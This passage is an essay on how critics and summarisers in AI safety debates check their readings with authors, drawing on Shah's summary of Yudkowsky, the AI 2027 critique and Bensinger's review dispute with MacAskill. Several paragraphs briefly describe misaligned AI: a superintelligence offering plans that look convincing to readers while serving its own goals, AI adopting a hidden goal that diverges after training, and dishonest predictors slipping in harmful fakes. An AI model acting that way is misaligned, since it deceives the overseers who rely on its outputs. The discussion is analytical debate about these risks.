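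Yudkowsky said he had thought of many ideas like these and didn't expect them to be enough. If people could see inside a network better, he said, they would have stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but still no way to make it stop. He then separated three things that "AI helping with alignment" could mean: a brilliant AI handing over a textbook from the future, which would be powerful and deadly; help with literature reviews, which would be safe and far too weak; or clever techniques for understanding and training networks, which he thought people would try anyway. Shah said he meant the third, and agreed that it was good to keep them apart.

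This clarification would have helped newsletter readers, but it never reached them. In the published summary, Ngo still suggests AI systems "that do better alignment research", and readers have to guess which kind. Shah also still called the question a major crux in his published opinion, although he had written on 7 November that the crux seemed to be how difficult alignment is. Both descriptions could be true, since how much such AI can help depends on how hard alignment is. Soares doubted even the second, because he wasn't convinced that Shah had understood which problems worried Yudkowsky.

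Yudkowsky argued with Shah for days but did not persuade him to drop any of the disagreements he planned to print. The only change Shah made to his opinion was to replace "narrow AI" with "non-scary AI".

The conversation took a lot of time, though, with long sessions on 6, 7 and 13 November, and Shah kept having to break off to sleep. By the second day Yudkowsky complained that it had become something with "Pending Replies instead of Scheduled Work Hours", and said that perhaps they shouldn't have such an open-ended chat in future. Jaan Tallinn, who was following along, wrote that he had learned a few things from the abstract parts but that the progress felt more tangible when they worked through a specific scenario.

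Shah mainly got from it a list of things he had misunderstood. One was the idea that a plan can be dangerous even if the AI only states it. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building advanced nanotechnology is dangerous, whoever makes it, which seemed obviously false to him because a well-meaning planner could make a safe one. On 8 November he realised that Yudkowsky was talking about a misaligned superintelligence, which would choose a plan that served its own goals but looked convincing to the people reading it, so reading the plan first wouldn't protect them.

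In the newsletter, Yudkowsky's answer still begins, "It is the plan itself that is risky". The sentences after it mention the wrong goal, so a careful reader can work out what he meant, but Shah also read carefully and had misunderstood the phrase. Yudkowsky had commented on that passage without objecting to the wording. He knew what it meant, so he had no reason to notice that it might mislead someone else. An author check can show that an author recognises his own view in a summary, but a summariser has to ask other readers to find out how they will understand it.

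Shah also found that he and Yudkowsky were using "corrigibility" differently. Yudkowsky, who says he invented the concept, meant whatever would keep an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. Shah had used it for AI that learns what people want it to do. The word appears in the summary as an example of Ngo's fourth point, and neither author had questioned it in the emails.

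### When the author has no better wording to offer

Yudkowsky gave Shah a replacement for the sentence about constraining goals, but Shah had used the same idea two sentences earlier, where he wrote that selecting AI systems for impressive abilities "does not constrain the goals" that the systems' plans serve. Shah asked Yudkowsky whether he should change that sentence too, and to what, since the argument seemed to need something there. The published emails contain no reply, and Shah printed the sentence unchanged. So issue 171 still explains a key step of Yudkowsky's argument in terms that Yudkowsky had said weren't his.

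Shah may already have had a better version. The day before, Soares had suggested that Shah try to explain, in a way Soares or Yudkowsky would accept, what would still be hard if people knew roughly which goal to give an AI. Shah wrote that even if they could train an AI on the right goal, it might adopt a different one that led to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later, for instance when it began building nanotechnology. Soares called this "passable" but said it left out the danger that a mistake on the first real attempt would kill everyone.

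Soares couldn't approve a summary on Yudkowsky's behalf. But in February 2022, about a month after the newsletter came out, Yudkowsky returned to a question from Shah that he had left unanswered the previous November because he ran out of energy. One of the two main reasons he gave was much the same explanation.

Authors sometimes object to a wording without being able to say what is wrong with it. In the November conversation, Shah said that the purpose of a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility was to check whether one could build a version of corrigibility compatible with a standard theory of rational choice. Soares gave his own account, which sounded to Shah like the same thing. Soares agreed that it might be, but said that phrases like "building a version" felt "foreign" to him, and he didn't know whether this pointed to an important difference.

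Shah then guessed at the difference, which neither of them would have found if he had simply deleted the phrase. He suggested that Soares might think of corrigibility and rational choice as two fixed kinds of behaviour, which either overlap or don't, so nobody can "make" them compatible. Soares said this was one of the main things that had felt off.

Shah took the safer course with the three passages he did delete, since the authors had rejected those statements and a summary can't misquote someone by leaving a sentence out. But the clause about there being no "agent" helped explain why Yudkowsky wasn't reassured by Ngo's hope that AI could be very intelligent without being very agentic, and a reader who shared that hope would want to know why. Yudkowsky said that if someone got stuck on the word "agent", he would ask them to do without it. Shah could have tried this, perhaps by writing that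 a plan can be dangerous even if the system that made it does nothing else, and then asked whether that was right.

Ngo had done something like this in September, when he summarized the first part of the debate and Yudkowsky commented on the summary. One sentence went through three versions in two days. Ngo first wrote that Yudkowsky believed alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that they were not on course to be good enough, and were missing by a long way. Ngo changed the sentence to say that they "will be very far from adequate", which corrected the size of the gap but kept the word "will". Yudkowsky explained that he was describing what would happen if people carried on as they were, not something inevitable. Ngo asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

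## Should critics show a draft to the people they criticise?

A summariser and an author both want an accurate summary, but a critic may have spent weeks on an argument that the author would rather nobody read. Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* that critics should usually share a draft anyway. He was writing about organisations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has supported a lot of AI safety work. He also posted the proposal on LessWrong, where people objected to it.

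### A week's notice and no duty to edit

Kaufman wanted more criticism of organisations. He thought even a post concluding that one was completely incompetent would be a good outcome, because people could then look for alternatives. But he thought critics should show the organisation a draft first unless the matter is urgent. Otherwise its staff have to either drop their other work to respond, perhaps over a weekend, or reply after most readers have moved on. Staff also tend to know important details that outsiders don't, and readers are better off seeing those next to the critique.

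He thought a week was usually enough time for the organisation to respond to a draft. The critic names a publication day and offers another day or two if needed. It is polite to wait longer if a key person is away, but the critic can refuse if the organisation keeps trying to move the date. She doesn't have to change the draft or argue about it in private. She can reply that she will publish it as it is and discuss any objections in the comments.

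Kaufman was mainly proposing a right of reply. His example of success was a critique of the Happier Lives Institute's estimate of how much one person's therapy benefits the rest of the household. The institute saw the critique in advance and published a detailed response when the critique came out.

In the LessWrong comments, Kaufman added an example of what he wanted to avoid. Someone had written a post asking why Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had given $1.6 million to a consulting firm. Kaufman thought the post read like an exposé of a corrupt grant, and that Founders Pledge was right to answer quickly. He pointed out that even if an answer gets as many readers as the original post, some people will have read only the post.

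Another commenter thought the same post only showed someone looking for information and not finding it. Neither had any figures on how readers reacted. A third person described a donor who reads something negative about the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives elsewhere and never sees the rebuttal, but admitted when challenged that the donor was made up. The harm from late replies is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured it.

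Kaufman admitted that the community would lose "a few good posts" under his proposal, though "a few" is a guess because nobody can count posts that were never written. Some people, himself included, find it much easier to write when they can publish straight away. He wrote the proposal in one sitting, and he doesn't always finish a post if he has to wait a week. He therefore asked organisations not to make critics feel guilty about refusing changes, and not to push for more time in ordinary cases. He still thought the proposal was worthwhile, because rushed replies are stressful to write and worse to read.

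### Would readers stop hearing about problems?

Someone from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied that nobody needs to check with Lightcone before criticising its work. They accepted that Lightcone's feedback might improve a critique, but worried about what people can conclude when they hear no criticism. People can trust an organisation's good reputation only if they would have heard about its failings. Public criticism of MIRI and of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had made the commenter more confident about how bad things had and hadn't been at both places.

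Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose one organisation in five has a serious problem, that somebody who knows about it publishes 80 percent of the time, and that nobody makes false accusations. If readers hear nothing about an organisation, the chance that it has a serious problem falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

The commenter guessed that having to contact the organisation first could add about 40 percent to the chance that some critics would publish a year late or never. If people who know about a problem publish only 40 percent of the time, silence is much less reassuring:

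(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

Readers would then have reason to think worse of every organisation that nobody has criticised, including the well-run ones. This argument is strongest for problems that only a few insiders know about. Any reader can find a bad argument in a public post, so it matters less there if one critic gives up.

Another commenter answered that contacting Lightcone could still be worthwhile. They wrote that criticism it hasn't seen in advance probably harms Lightcone less than it harms most organisations, but still does some harm. If a critic finds it easy to send an email, doing so will often improve her post enough to justify the effort.

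Both commenters can be right, because one was discussing what an individual critic should do and the other what everyone should expect of critics. Once people expect critics to share drafts, readers can hold it against a critic who hasn't. The Lightcone commenter feared that readers would suspect such a critic of bad faith and dismiss the rest of her post. Kaufman didn't want anyone to downvote a post for this reason. He hoped to encourage draft sharing by having critics mention that they had sent a draft and organisations thank them for it. But if most critiques come to mention this, readers will notice when one doesn't.

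Expecting critics to share drafts would be hardest on people who feel that an organisation has harmed them. The Lightcone commenter remembered feeling so disliked by their university professors that they couldn't bring themselves to hand in a finished problem set. A former employee who feels tricked by a company may likewise prefer saying nothing to telling it that she is about to criticise it. She may also fear retaliation, as the commenter thought a former employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would have before it collapsed.

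Kaufman responded by adding an exception for critics who expect an organisation to retaliate or behave badly, or who have had a bad experience with it and want no further contact. The commenter thought this helped a lot, but had also pointed out that frightened people are often afraid to say so. If readers ask such a critic why she didn't share her draft, her honest answer would be another accusation against the organisation, so the exception will protect her only if readers don't demand a reason.

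A different commenter asked whether people who praise an organisation should have to show their drafts to its biggest critics. Kaufman liked the idea but couldn't see how to do it, since a writer often doesn't know who those critics are. He imagined a mailing list for each organisation where anyone could see forthcoming posts about it, but he wouldn't trust a large group of strangers with unpublished drafts. So under his proposal, an alignment lab gets a week to prepare for an unfavourable post about its safety work, but critics of that work get no warning of a favourable post, which may contain just as many mistakes.

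### How can a critic share a draft without losing control of it?

An organisation can block a critique by repeatedly delaying it. It might ask for a few more days, then for a call, then for time to consult a colleague, until after two months the critic has lost interest. The critic can guard against this by putting three dates in her first email: the day she plans to publish, the day by which the organisation must ask for a delay, and the latest day to which she will postpone.

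The critic should say in the same email whether she is willing to revise. If she is, she can offer to read one round of corrections only, and point out the claims she is least sure of. If she isn't, the organisation can spend the week writing its reply instead of trying to persuade her. Kaufman's week is a little short for a busy team, and two weeks would also be reasonable.

A critic who wants to stay anonymous can write from a pseudonymous forum account, which hides her email address from the recipient. The moderators of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum have offered to contact organisations on a critic's behalf. They encourage critics to share drafts but don't punish those who choose not to. They usually don't expect critics to share a comment in advance, because few people would still be reading the thread by the time the organisation answered.

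Sharing a draft still requires some trust. One EA Forum user described an organisation that promised to keep a draft confidential and then forwarded it to the person the critic wanted to keep it from. The user believed this was an honest mistake, but a critic can't undo a mistake like that.

The same user complained that it is very annoying to discover new facts after finishing a draft, which may have taken 30 hours to write. The user wanted organisations to talk to potential critics much earlier, while acknowledging that they would waste some time on people whose criticisms are weak or who never write anything. A critic can save both sides time by sending the organisation her two or three central factual claims before she starts writing.

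Another writer has a good rule for handling replies. If the person criticised shows that the draft is plainly wrong, or that it attributes to them something they didn't say, the writer corrects it. If they send a counter-argument that doesn't convince the writer, the writer includes it in a box inside the published post. This corrects misrepresentations and lets readers judge the remaining disagreements. The person criticised also doesn't have to worry that readers will miss a comment further down the page.

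Some people prefer to clear up misunderstandings in public, because other readers may have misunderstood the same thing. This is a good point when the original text is confusing. If a critic misreads an ambiguous paragraph, learns from the author what it meant and deletes her objection, everyone else who misread it will go on doing so. She can avoid this by including in her published criticism how she first read the paragraph and what the author told her.

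### What did sharing the draft change in the AI 2027 critique?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. Its authors supported it with a model of when AI would be able to do all the coding of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. That June, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the write-up and the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind as it kept spreading.

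Before publishing, the critic had been "badgering" several of the authors for weeks about one graph, and Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, had read the critique for factual errors.

The simpler version of the model starts from data collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a person would need. The authors extended this trend into the future. They gave roughly 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling in task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

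4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can handle tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether it starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal thought the authors had given almost no reason to believe in such a strange curve. The table lists this objection and four others, with the outcome of each.

| titotal's objection | Before publication | Afterwards |
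|---|---|---|
| The authors wrongly took shorter delays between training and releasing AI models as a sign of accelerating progress | Lifland agreed to remove the argument | The authors confirmed that titotal had convinced them |
| A graph that the authors shared as their forecast didn't come from the model | Lifland plotted real runs and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative | The authors apologised and promised to fix it |
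| A curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, plays no part in the simulation | Lifland promised to make this clear | titotal withdrew a charge of falsehood but still found the write-up misleading |
| The model implies that AI has already sped up AI research far too much | No agreement mentioned | The authors found a bug, and fixing it delayed their median forecast by about nine months |
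| The authors had little reason to use the accelerating curve | Lifland disagreed | The authors wished they had given it more weight |

In the first three rows, the contact led the authors to correct their own work or promise to. Kaufman mostly discussed how advance notice helps an organisation reply, but here it also avoided some argument, because the critique could record what Lifland had already conceded.

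The charge titotal withdrew was probably the most serious in the critique. The simulation uses the forecasters' own estimates of when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, and titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these estimates out of the write-up. They were in a table in an earlier section, and he apologised for alleging a falsehood. Either Lifland missed the mistake when he read the draft, or titotal added it later. Other people caught mistakes too. titotal had written that an AI able to do a task that would take a person a thousand years would be superintelligent, and he changed this after somebody pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to develop.

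Lifland posted a long reply on the EA Forum less than five hours after the critique appeared there. He accepted several mistakes, awarded titotal $500 under a scheme for rewarding corrections, and explained where he and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo still disagreed with the critique. He could hardly have done this so quickly without seeing the critique beforehand.

But the reply was weakest on the objection that turned out to matter most. titotal had calculated that the model implied AI progress was already 66 percent faster than in 2022, but one of the model's forecasters had guessed that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. Lifland wrote that he and Kokotajlo hadn't had the chance to look closely at this part of the critique, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. He also wrote that titotal's points weren't strong enough to move their median forecast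 significantly, then edited the comment to say they plausibly would.

Months later, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleagues traced the problem largely to a bug in the code. Fixing it accounts for the nine months in the table. After they also dealt with points from another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of their own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability that AI would reach the coding threshold by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

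Advance notice therefore got readers a prompt reply, but a team may need more than a week or two to discover that its critic is right. Lifland handled this well by admitting which part he hadn't examined. A team that wanted to look fully prepared might have defended the speed-up more confidently and found it harder to back down.

The two sides understood each other well enough, but neither the draft nor the later response settled their main disagreement, which was about AI. The authors argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, so the curve has to steepen at some point. They also expect that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which such an AI would already have. titotal had answered an earlier version of the first argument by pointing out that a person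 given a vast but finite amount of time could do a great deal, so he saw no reason for the limit to become infinite.

They also disagreed about how such a model should be used. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on it. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

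Talking to the authors doesn't seem to have softened the critique by titotal, who thanked them for being helpful and kind but still called their model "bad" in the title. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the substance but thought titotal could have left that word out. Still, these authors were offering money for corrections, so the case is poor evidence of how a more defensive organisation would treat a critic.

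### When does only the target know the facts?

titotal could have written nearly all of the critique without talking to anyone, because the write-up, the code and METR's results were public. He found out that the RE-Bench curve plays no part in the simulation by searching the code, and any reader who doubted him could do the same.

The authors could add only what the write-up left out. Lifland explained that the disputed graph was meant to give a rough sense of the model, and that the forecasters had kept the RE-Bench curve in mind when they made their estimates. This helps explain the authors' intentions, but it doesn't make the graph or write-up more accurate. Lifland had also put an updated model on the website without announcing it. titotal noticed, but another critic might easily have spent weeks on the old version, and an email to the authors would have prevented that.

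Sharing a draft critique of a published argument improves accuracy less than the practice's supporters suggest, because readers can also catch many of the mistakes it catches. The better reason to share a draft is that the author can reply the day the critique is published. How much this matters depends on how many readers would never return to see a later reply.

Some EA Forum users make a similar distinction. They would expect notice of criticism of a person or an organisation, but not of disagreement with a report or an academic article. One of them objected that the two can be hard to separate. If a critic shows that a charity evaluator badly overestimated a charity, she disagrees with a report, but she also casts doubt on the evaluator's competence, and the charity may lose its funding. *AI 2027* is similar, because a bug in the code is bad for its authors' reputation as forecasters.

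A better test is whether readers could discover the mistake themselves. Suppose a critic writes that an alignment lab has abandoned a safety project because it has published nothing on it for a year. The lab may have abandoned it, or it may have five people still working on it. Readers can't find out by comparing her text with the lab's, so if she is wrong, her statement will stand until the lab answers. She could have found out by emailing the lab. The lab has an interest in the answer, though, so she should also ask for something she can print, such as the name of the person in charge or a date for the next results.

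The critiques that most need checking are often the riskiest to share in draft. In 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone investigated how Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, had treated people who worked for it. Much of the conduct happened in private, so readers had no text to check his account against. Nonlinear disputed the account and asked for time to send evidence, but Pace declined to delay publication. Nonlinear also threatened to sue him and Lightcone for libel "if published as is". David Seiler, who knew neither side, later commented that he too would have taken this as a threat that depended on whether Pace made changes. In the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs, so defending a libel case can be expensive for a small organisation even if it wins.

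A critic who fears pressure from the people she criticises can check facts with them without sending them the draft. An alignment lab can tell her, for example, whether a project is still running without learning what she plans to conclude from it. The lab loses the chance to prepare a full reply, but she is much less likely to publish something false about its work.

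## What can an author's reply under a critique put right?

An author can still reply in public if a critic never showed her a draft, or showed her one and kept the mistake. How much this helps depends on what the critic got wrong and where readers find her reply. In 2018 Yudkowsky published a critique of Christiano's main research proposal with Christiano's replies in the text. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill had to reply in the comment section after a critic attributed to him several views he rejects.

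### Christiano's replies inside Yudkowsky's critique

Christiano wanted to build a powerful AI out of weaker ones that already behave well. Developers would start with an AI that imitates a person working for a short time, such as a day. Many copies would then work together on a question too hard for one copy, each handling a small piece and passing on the result. Christiano calls this amplification. Because the group would be slow and expensive to run, the developers would train a single new AI to give the answers the group would give, then make copies of the new AI and repeat the process. The Go program AlphaGo worked similarly. It searched through possible moves, a neural network learned to predict what the search would find, and the improved network made the next search better. Christiano hoped each round would make the AI more capable without making it less aligned.

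Yudkowsky couldn't see how all the parts of this plan could work at once. He wrote up his objections in March 2018, warning that he might be criticising a straw version of the idea. When he published them, he included about 15 replies from Christiano, each below the passage it answered. In the last reply, Christiano wrote that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, "though not his account of my current beliefs".

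Yudkowsky's clearest mistake about Christiano's beliefs concerned imitation. He worried about what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, because they can easily test whether it does. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky thought Christiano planned to avoid this problem by having an AI imitate people exactly, since a perfect copy of a decent person has no hidden purposes that the person lacks. He said this kind of thinking was why he was still excited about Christiano's work. He then argued at length that only something like a superintelligence could imitate anyone so well, so the developers would need a very dangerous AI before they could begin.

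Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but that he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a smarter AI examine the weaker one's thinking for harmful side effects, and to look for situations where an AI was especially likely to behave badly. He thought both would be hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

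This reply corrects a misreading. A reader might be suspicious of it because it let Christiano avoid a strong objection, but he also had to disown the idea that Yudkowsky admired most, and he told his critics exactly where to direct their next objections.

Another mistake came from a private conversation. Yudkowsky remembered a scheme in which developers train a million AIs to predict what a person would do, hoping that at least one is honest, and then expose the others by testing their predictions against real people. Running a million AIs to get the work of one would be hopelessly expensive. Christiano replied that he had suggested the scheme as one of three approaches when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. The plan never depended on it, and he had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold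 one would almost certainly make the project fail. A careful reader of Christiano's posts could not have corrected the mistake, because the scheme came from a conversation and Christiano had changed his mind afterwards.

Christiano's first reply mostly fills a gap in Yudkowsky's critique, though it looks like another correction. Yudkowsky had argued that well-behaved parts don't guarantee a well-behaved whole. If thousands of kind people each follow a few rules for changing symbols on paper, together they may be running a program that none of them understands, and their kindness won't affect what it does. Christiano answered that he wasn't arguing that a system is aligned because its parts are. Yudkowsky hadn't accused him of this. He expected Christiano to agree on the point, and had written that he didn't know what narrower assumption Christiano wanted to use.

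Christiano stated the assumption in his reply. He thinks a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so developers should start with weak AIs that don't do this and combine them only in ways that don't introduce such optimisation. Readers now know what the plan depends on, but not how developers would recognise a safe way to combine the AIs. A few paragraphs later, Christiano conceded that even aligned AIs could carry out misaligned optimisation together, in which case "we're back to square one".

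In other replies, Christiano contests the argument itself. Yudkowsky had tried to calculate how many observations of real people it would take to expose one dishonest predictor. Suppose the predictor takes one millionth of the probability it should give to honest messages and gives it to harmful fakes. Each honest message that the developers observe then lowers its credibility, relative to an honest predictor, by about one part in a million. After seven million observations, its relative credibility has fallen to:

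(1 − 0.000001)^7,000,000 ≈ e^−7 ≈ 1/1,100

Yudkowsky doubled the number of observations to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some dishonest ones would get lucky. Each observation required a person to think for a day. He admitted he might be wrong about the figure. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of observations per dishonest predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He called this a tricky maths problem, but not a very scary one compared with the others. He gave no calculation, so readers can learn from his reply how worried he was but can't check whether he was right.

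Yudkowsky also asked how AIs that each run for one day, and can barely learn algebra in that time, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano thought such AIs could do things that seemed to him even harder than that. Neither could settle this disagreement by explaining what he had meant. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

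The placement of the replies helps most with the mistake about imitation. Before she has read most of the argument against perfect copies, a reader learns that Christiano doesn't rely on them. If he had said this in a comment at the bottom, the argument might already have persuaded her, and she would have had to work out which paragraphs no longer applied. The replies also show how much the two men agreed on, since Christiano accepts at least part of Yudkowsky's point in more than half of them.

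But Yudkowsky left his own text almost unchanged. Near the end, he lists what he would have to believe before he took the plan seriously, including that imperfect imitations keep the goodness of the people they copy. Christiano had already replied that he only needed the imitations to avoid harmful optimisation, even if they made many other mistakes. A reader has to remember that reply to notice that Yudkowsky's condition doesn't quite fit the plan.

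### How Bensinger misread MacAskill's review

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments must stop the race to build it. MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, posted a short review on X. He found the arguments worse than he had expected and disliked the proposal for a ban. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger (2025) wrote that MacAskill agreed that companies were racing to build AI that threatens the whole world and was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen".

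Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, hedged this account with phrases such as "as far as I can tell", but the hedges are easy to forget by the end of his list of MacAskill's supposed reasons. One of these reasons was that the most reckless AI companies would turn out to be careful and responsible, or that more cautious companies would somehow stop them. Bensinger added that the cautious companies would have to do this without government monitoring of computing power, "because Will thinks government compute monitoring is a bad idea".

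A badly worded passage in the review caused part of the trouble. MacAskill quoted the book's demand to make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. He dismissed the proposal as extremely unlikely to happen, harmful if governments implemented it poorly, and a distraction from more concrete technical and governance work. Bensinger read this as a rejection of almost any government limit on the race.

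Habryka commented that the words literally meant this, but that MacAskill was very unlikely to be trying to say it. He guessed that MacAskill was objecting to an immediate worldwide ban with crude tools, and supported regulation that could slow AI down, including monitoring and perhaps pauses under some conditions. MacAskill later agreed that he had worded the passage poorly, in the way Habryka had described.

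Habryka's version also needed correcting. He had mentioned a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as an example of a crude tool. Another commenter assumed Habryka knew this was a straw man, but pointed it out for other readers. The book gives more than eight of the most advanced chips from 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring, so that others can check that the owner isn't using them to bring superintelligence closer.

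Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contacted Bensinger privately because the post had shocked him. He had first taken its account of MacAskill for "a ridiculous straw man" and wondered whether Bensinger was being dishonest, but came to think that he was genuinely confused. Bensinger later published their conversation, to which Shlegeris had added a list of what he thought MacAskill was claiming in the review:

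- AI takeover, and human extinction as a result of it, is much less likely than Bensinger thinks.
- This isn't because AI companies are careful and on track to solve alignment. MacAskill is more optimistic about what will happen if they are neither very careful nor very competent.
- The book's arguments have important weaknesses.
- The book's strategic conclusions are wrong.

The second item contradicts Bensinger's account most directly. A person can think a reckless driver will probably get home safely without thinking he drives well.

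Shlegeris also suggested a possible cause of the mistake. In his experience, people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "my plan is Y, and it guarantees that this will be fine", even though Y may not be a plan. MacAskill had written, for example, that people could use somewhat weaker AIs to help align the next generation, and that the authors had skipped over this period. Bensinger told Habryka that this "certainly sounds like a proposal" to advance AI as fast as possible. A commenter replied that MacAskill was only pointing out a hole in the argument that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

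Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his interpretation, though he didn't think the right one would have been easy to guess. He thought he should have asked MacAskill, in a series of dilemmas, which of two awkward consequences he accepted, instead of setting out a best guess and arguing with it. This is good advice for any critic who is unsure what an author thinks, because asking a question doesn't attribute a view to the author.

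But he still thought that MacAskill had been "cagey or spin-y" and could very easily have prevented the misunderstanding. Shlegeris disagreed with him.

### What MacAskill corrected and what he conceded

MacAskill replied on LessWrong and cross-posted to the EA Forum, apologising for the delay. He said that Bensinger had misunderstood him and addressed the most serious errors one at a time, often admitting that they contained some truth.

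| Bensinger's account of MacAskill's view | MacAskill's answer | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should more or less sit back | He "really" doesn't think that, and wants a wide range of technical and governance measures | Many readers wouldn't know his broader views, so he had some sympathy with complaints about the review's mood |
| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He definitely disagrees, because it's good for society to have more options | He worded the passage on regulation poorly |
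| AI that does AI research won't speed up progress too much | He expects massive acceleration and thinks it's the key challenge | His best guess is three to five years of progress in one year, which is less than some others predict |
| The builders of superintelligence will use their power wisely | He expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes fine | Nothing |
| The world should race to build superintelligence | He has written about the need to slow down once AI begins to improve itself rapidly | He leans towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good |

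The last row best shows what an author can add. MacAskill leans slightly towards speeding AI up now and wants to slow it down later. He thinks faster progress now would make the later burst of self-improvement less sudden, partly because a shortage of computing power would hold that burst back, and would alert society to the danger sooner. Readers of Bensinger's post would think that MacAskill wanted a race, and if he had simply denied it, they would probably have thought he wanted to slow AI down now. People can reasonably object to his actual view, but they could hardly have worked it out from the passages Bensinger quoted.

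MacAskill also used the reply to fill a gap in his review. A commenter on Bensinger's post had written that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". Another said they would have felt dramatically better about the review if MacAskill had added that sentence and changed nothing else. MacAskill quoted the sentence in his reply as his own view, and added that the current situation was crazy. This partly supported Bensinger's complaint that readers of the review wouldn't realise how much MacAskill agreed with MIRI.

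Shlegeris thought that the book's authors were partly to blame for the review's emphasis, because they had centred the book on the claim that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. He thought it was reasonable for MacAskill to focus on that claim rather than on weaker ones he accepted. Bensinger agreed that critics could do this, but wanted them to also mention important points of agreement, especially on X, where fewer readers know the background. A short review can't list everything its writer agrees with, but one sentence on whether governments should be able to slow AI down would have prevented much of this dispute.

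Correcting the misreadings made the remaining disagreement easier to see. Bensinger had also corrected a misreading of the book. Some people think its authors regard all current alignment work as irrelevant because superintelligence will be so different from today's AI, but he explained that they regard it as insufficient. MacAskill accepted the distinction, then asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work would be insufficient, even with help from much better AI and some extra time, and that only a global moratorium could make a difference. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. MacAskill said that he was unlikely to respond further.

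### Could a language model have caught the mistakes?

Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had asked AI models about the post and that, based on the review alone, they had rated its summary of MacAskill inaccurate and unfair. He suggested that Bensinger try checking summaries this way in future. He named only Anthropic's Claude, whose answer he described as basically the same as his own. The agreement mattered to him because he knows MacAskill and has talked to him about AI risk, so he might have been reading things into the review that a stranger wouldn't find there.

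A model is well suited to part of this job. It can search a review for any statement that monitoring computing power is a bad idea and report that there isn't one, which the critic can confirm in a few minutes. It can also point out a line the critic has passed over. MacAskill wrote that the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger said that the line hadn't stood out to him at all, and that it could have been a polite way of describing a risk of 1 in 10,000. A model that put the line next to Bensinger's summary would at least have made him decide whether to take it literally.

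Deciding what MacAskill believed is much harder. The literal wording of his passage on regulation supported Bensinger, and Habryka rejected the literal reading only because he doubted that MacAskill held such a strange view. A model could do no more than make the same guess. It also couldn't have learned from the passages about a ban and a gradual build-up of AI that MacAskill leans towards faster progress now. He left that belief out, so even the much better models released since 2025 couldn't recover it from those passages.

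An overall verdict such as "inaccurate and unfair" also doesn't distinguish between these cases. Bensinger's claim about monitoring went beyond anything MacAskill had written about it, while he read the passage on the ban too literally. With a separate answer to each claim, he would have known to delete the first and ask MacAskill about the second.

A model's reading can't show how people read the review either. Bensinger still expected most readers to come away with an impression similar to his, and to miss that MacAskill found the situation scary or the companies reckless. Shlegeris disagreed. MacAskill's post had more than 100,000 views, so the obvious way to find out would be to ask some of its readers. MacAskill relied on a model for a similar question about the book. He hoped to keep his own biases out, so he had GPT-5 Pro describe what the authors argue, and then what readers will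 think the book is about. Anyone can check the first description against the book, but the second is a prediction, not evidence of what readers actually thought.

The verdict may also depend on the wording of the question, since asking a model whether a summary is unfair may push it towards yes. The published conversation doesn't include Shlegeris's question. Claude may also have encountered MacAskill's other writing in training, in which case it wasn't quite the outside reader Shlegeris needed. It would be safer to give the model both texts, ask it to quote the sentence that supports each claim in the summary, and have it answer "none" where it can't find one.

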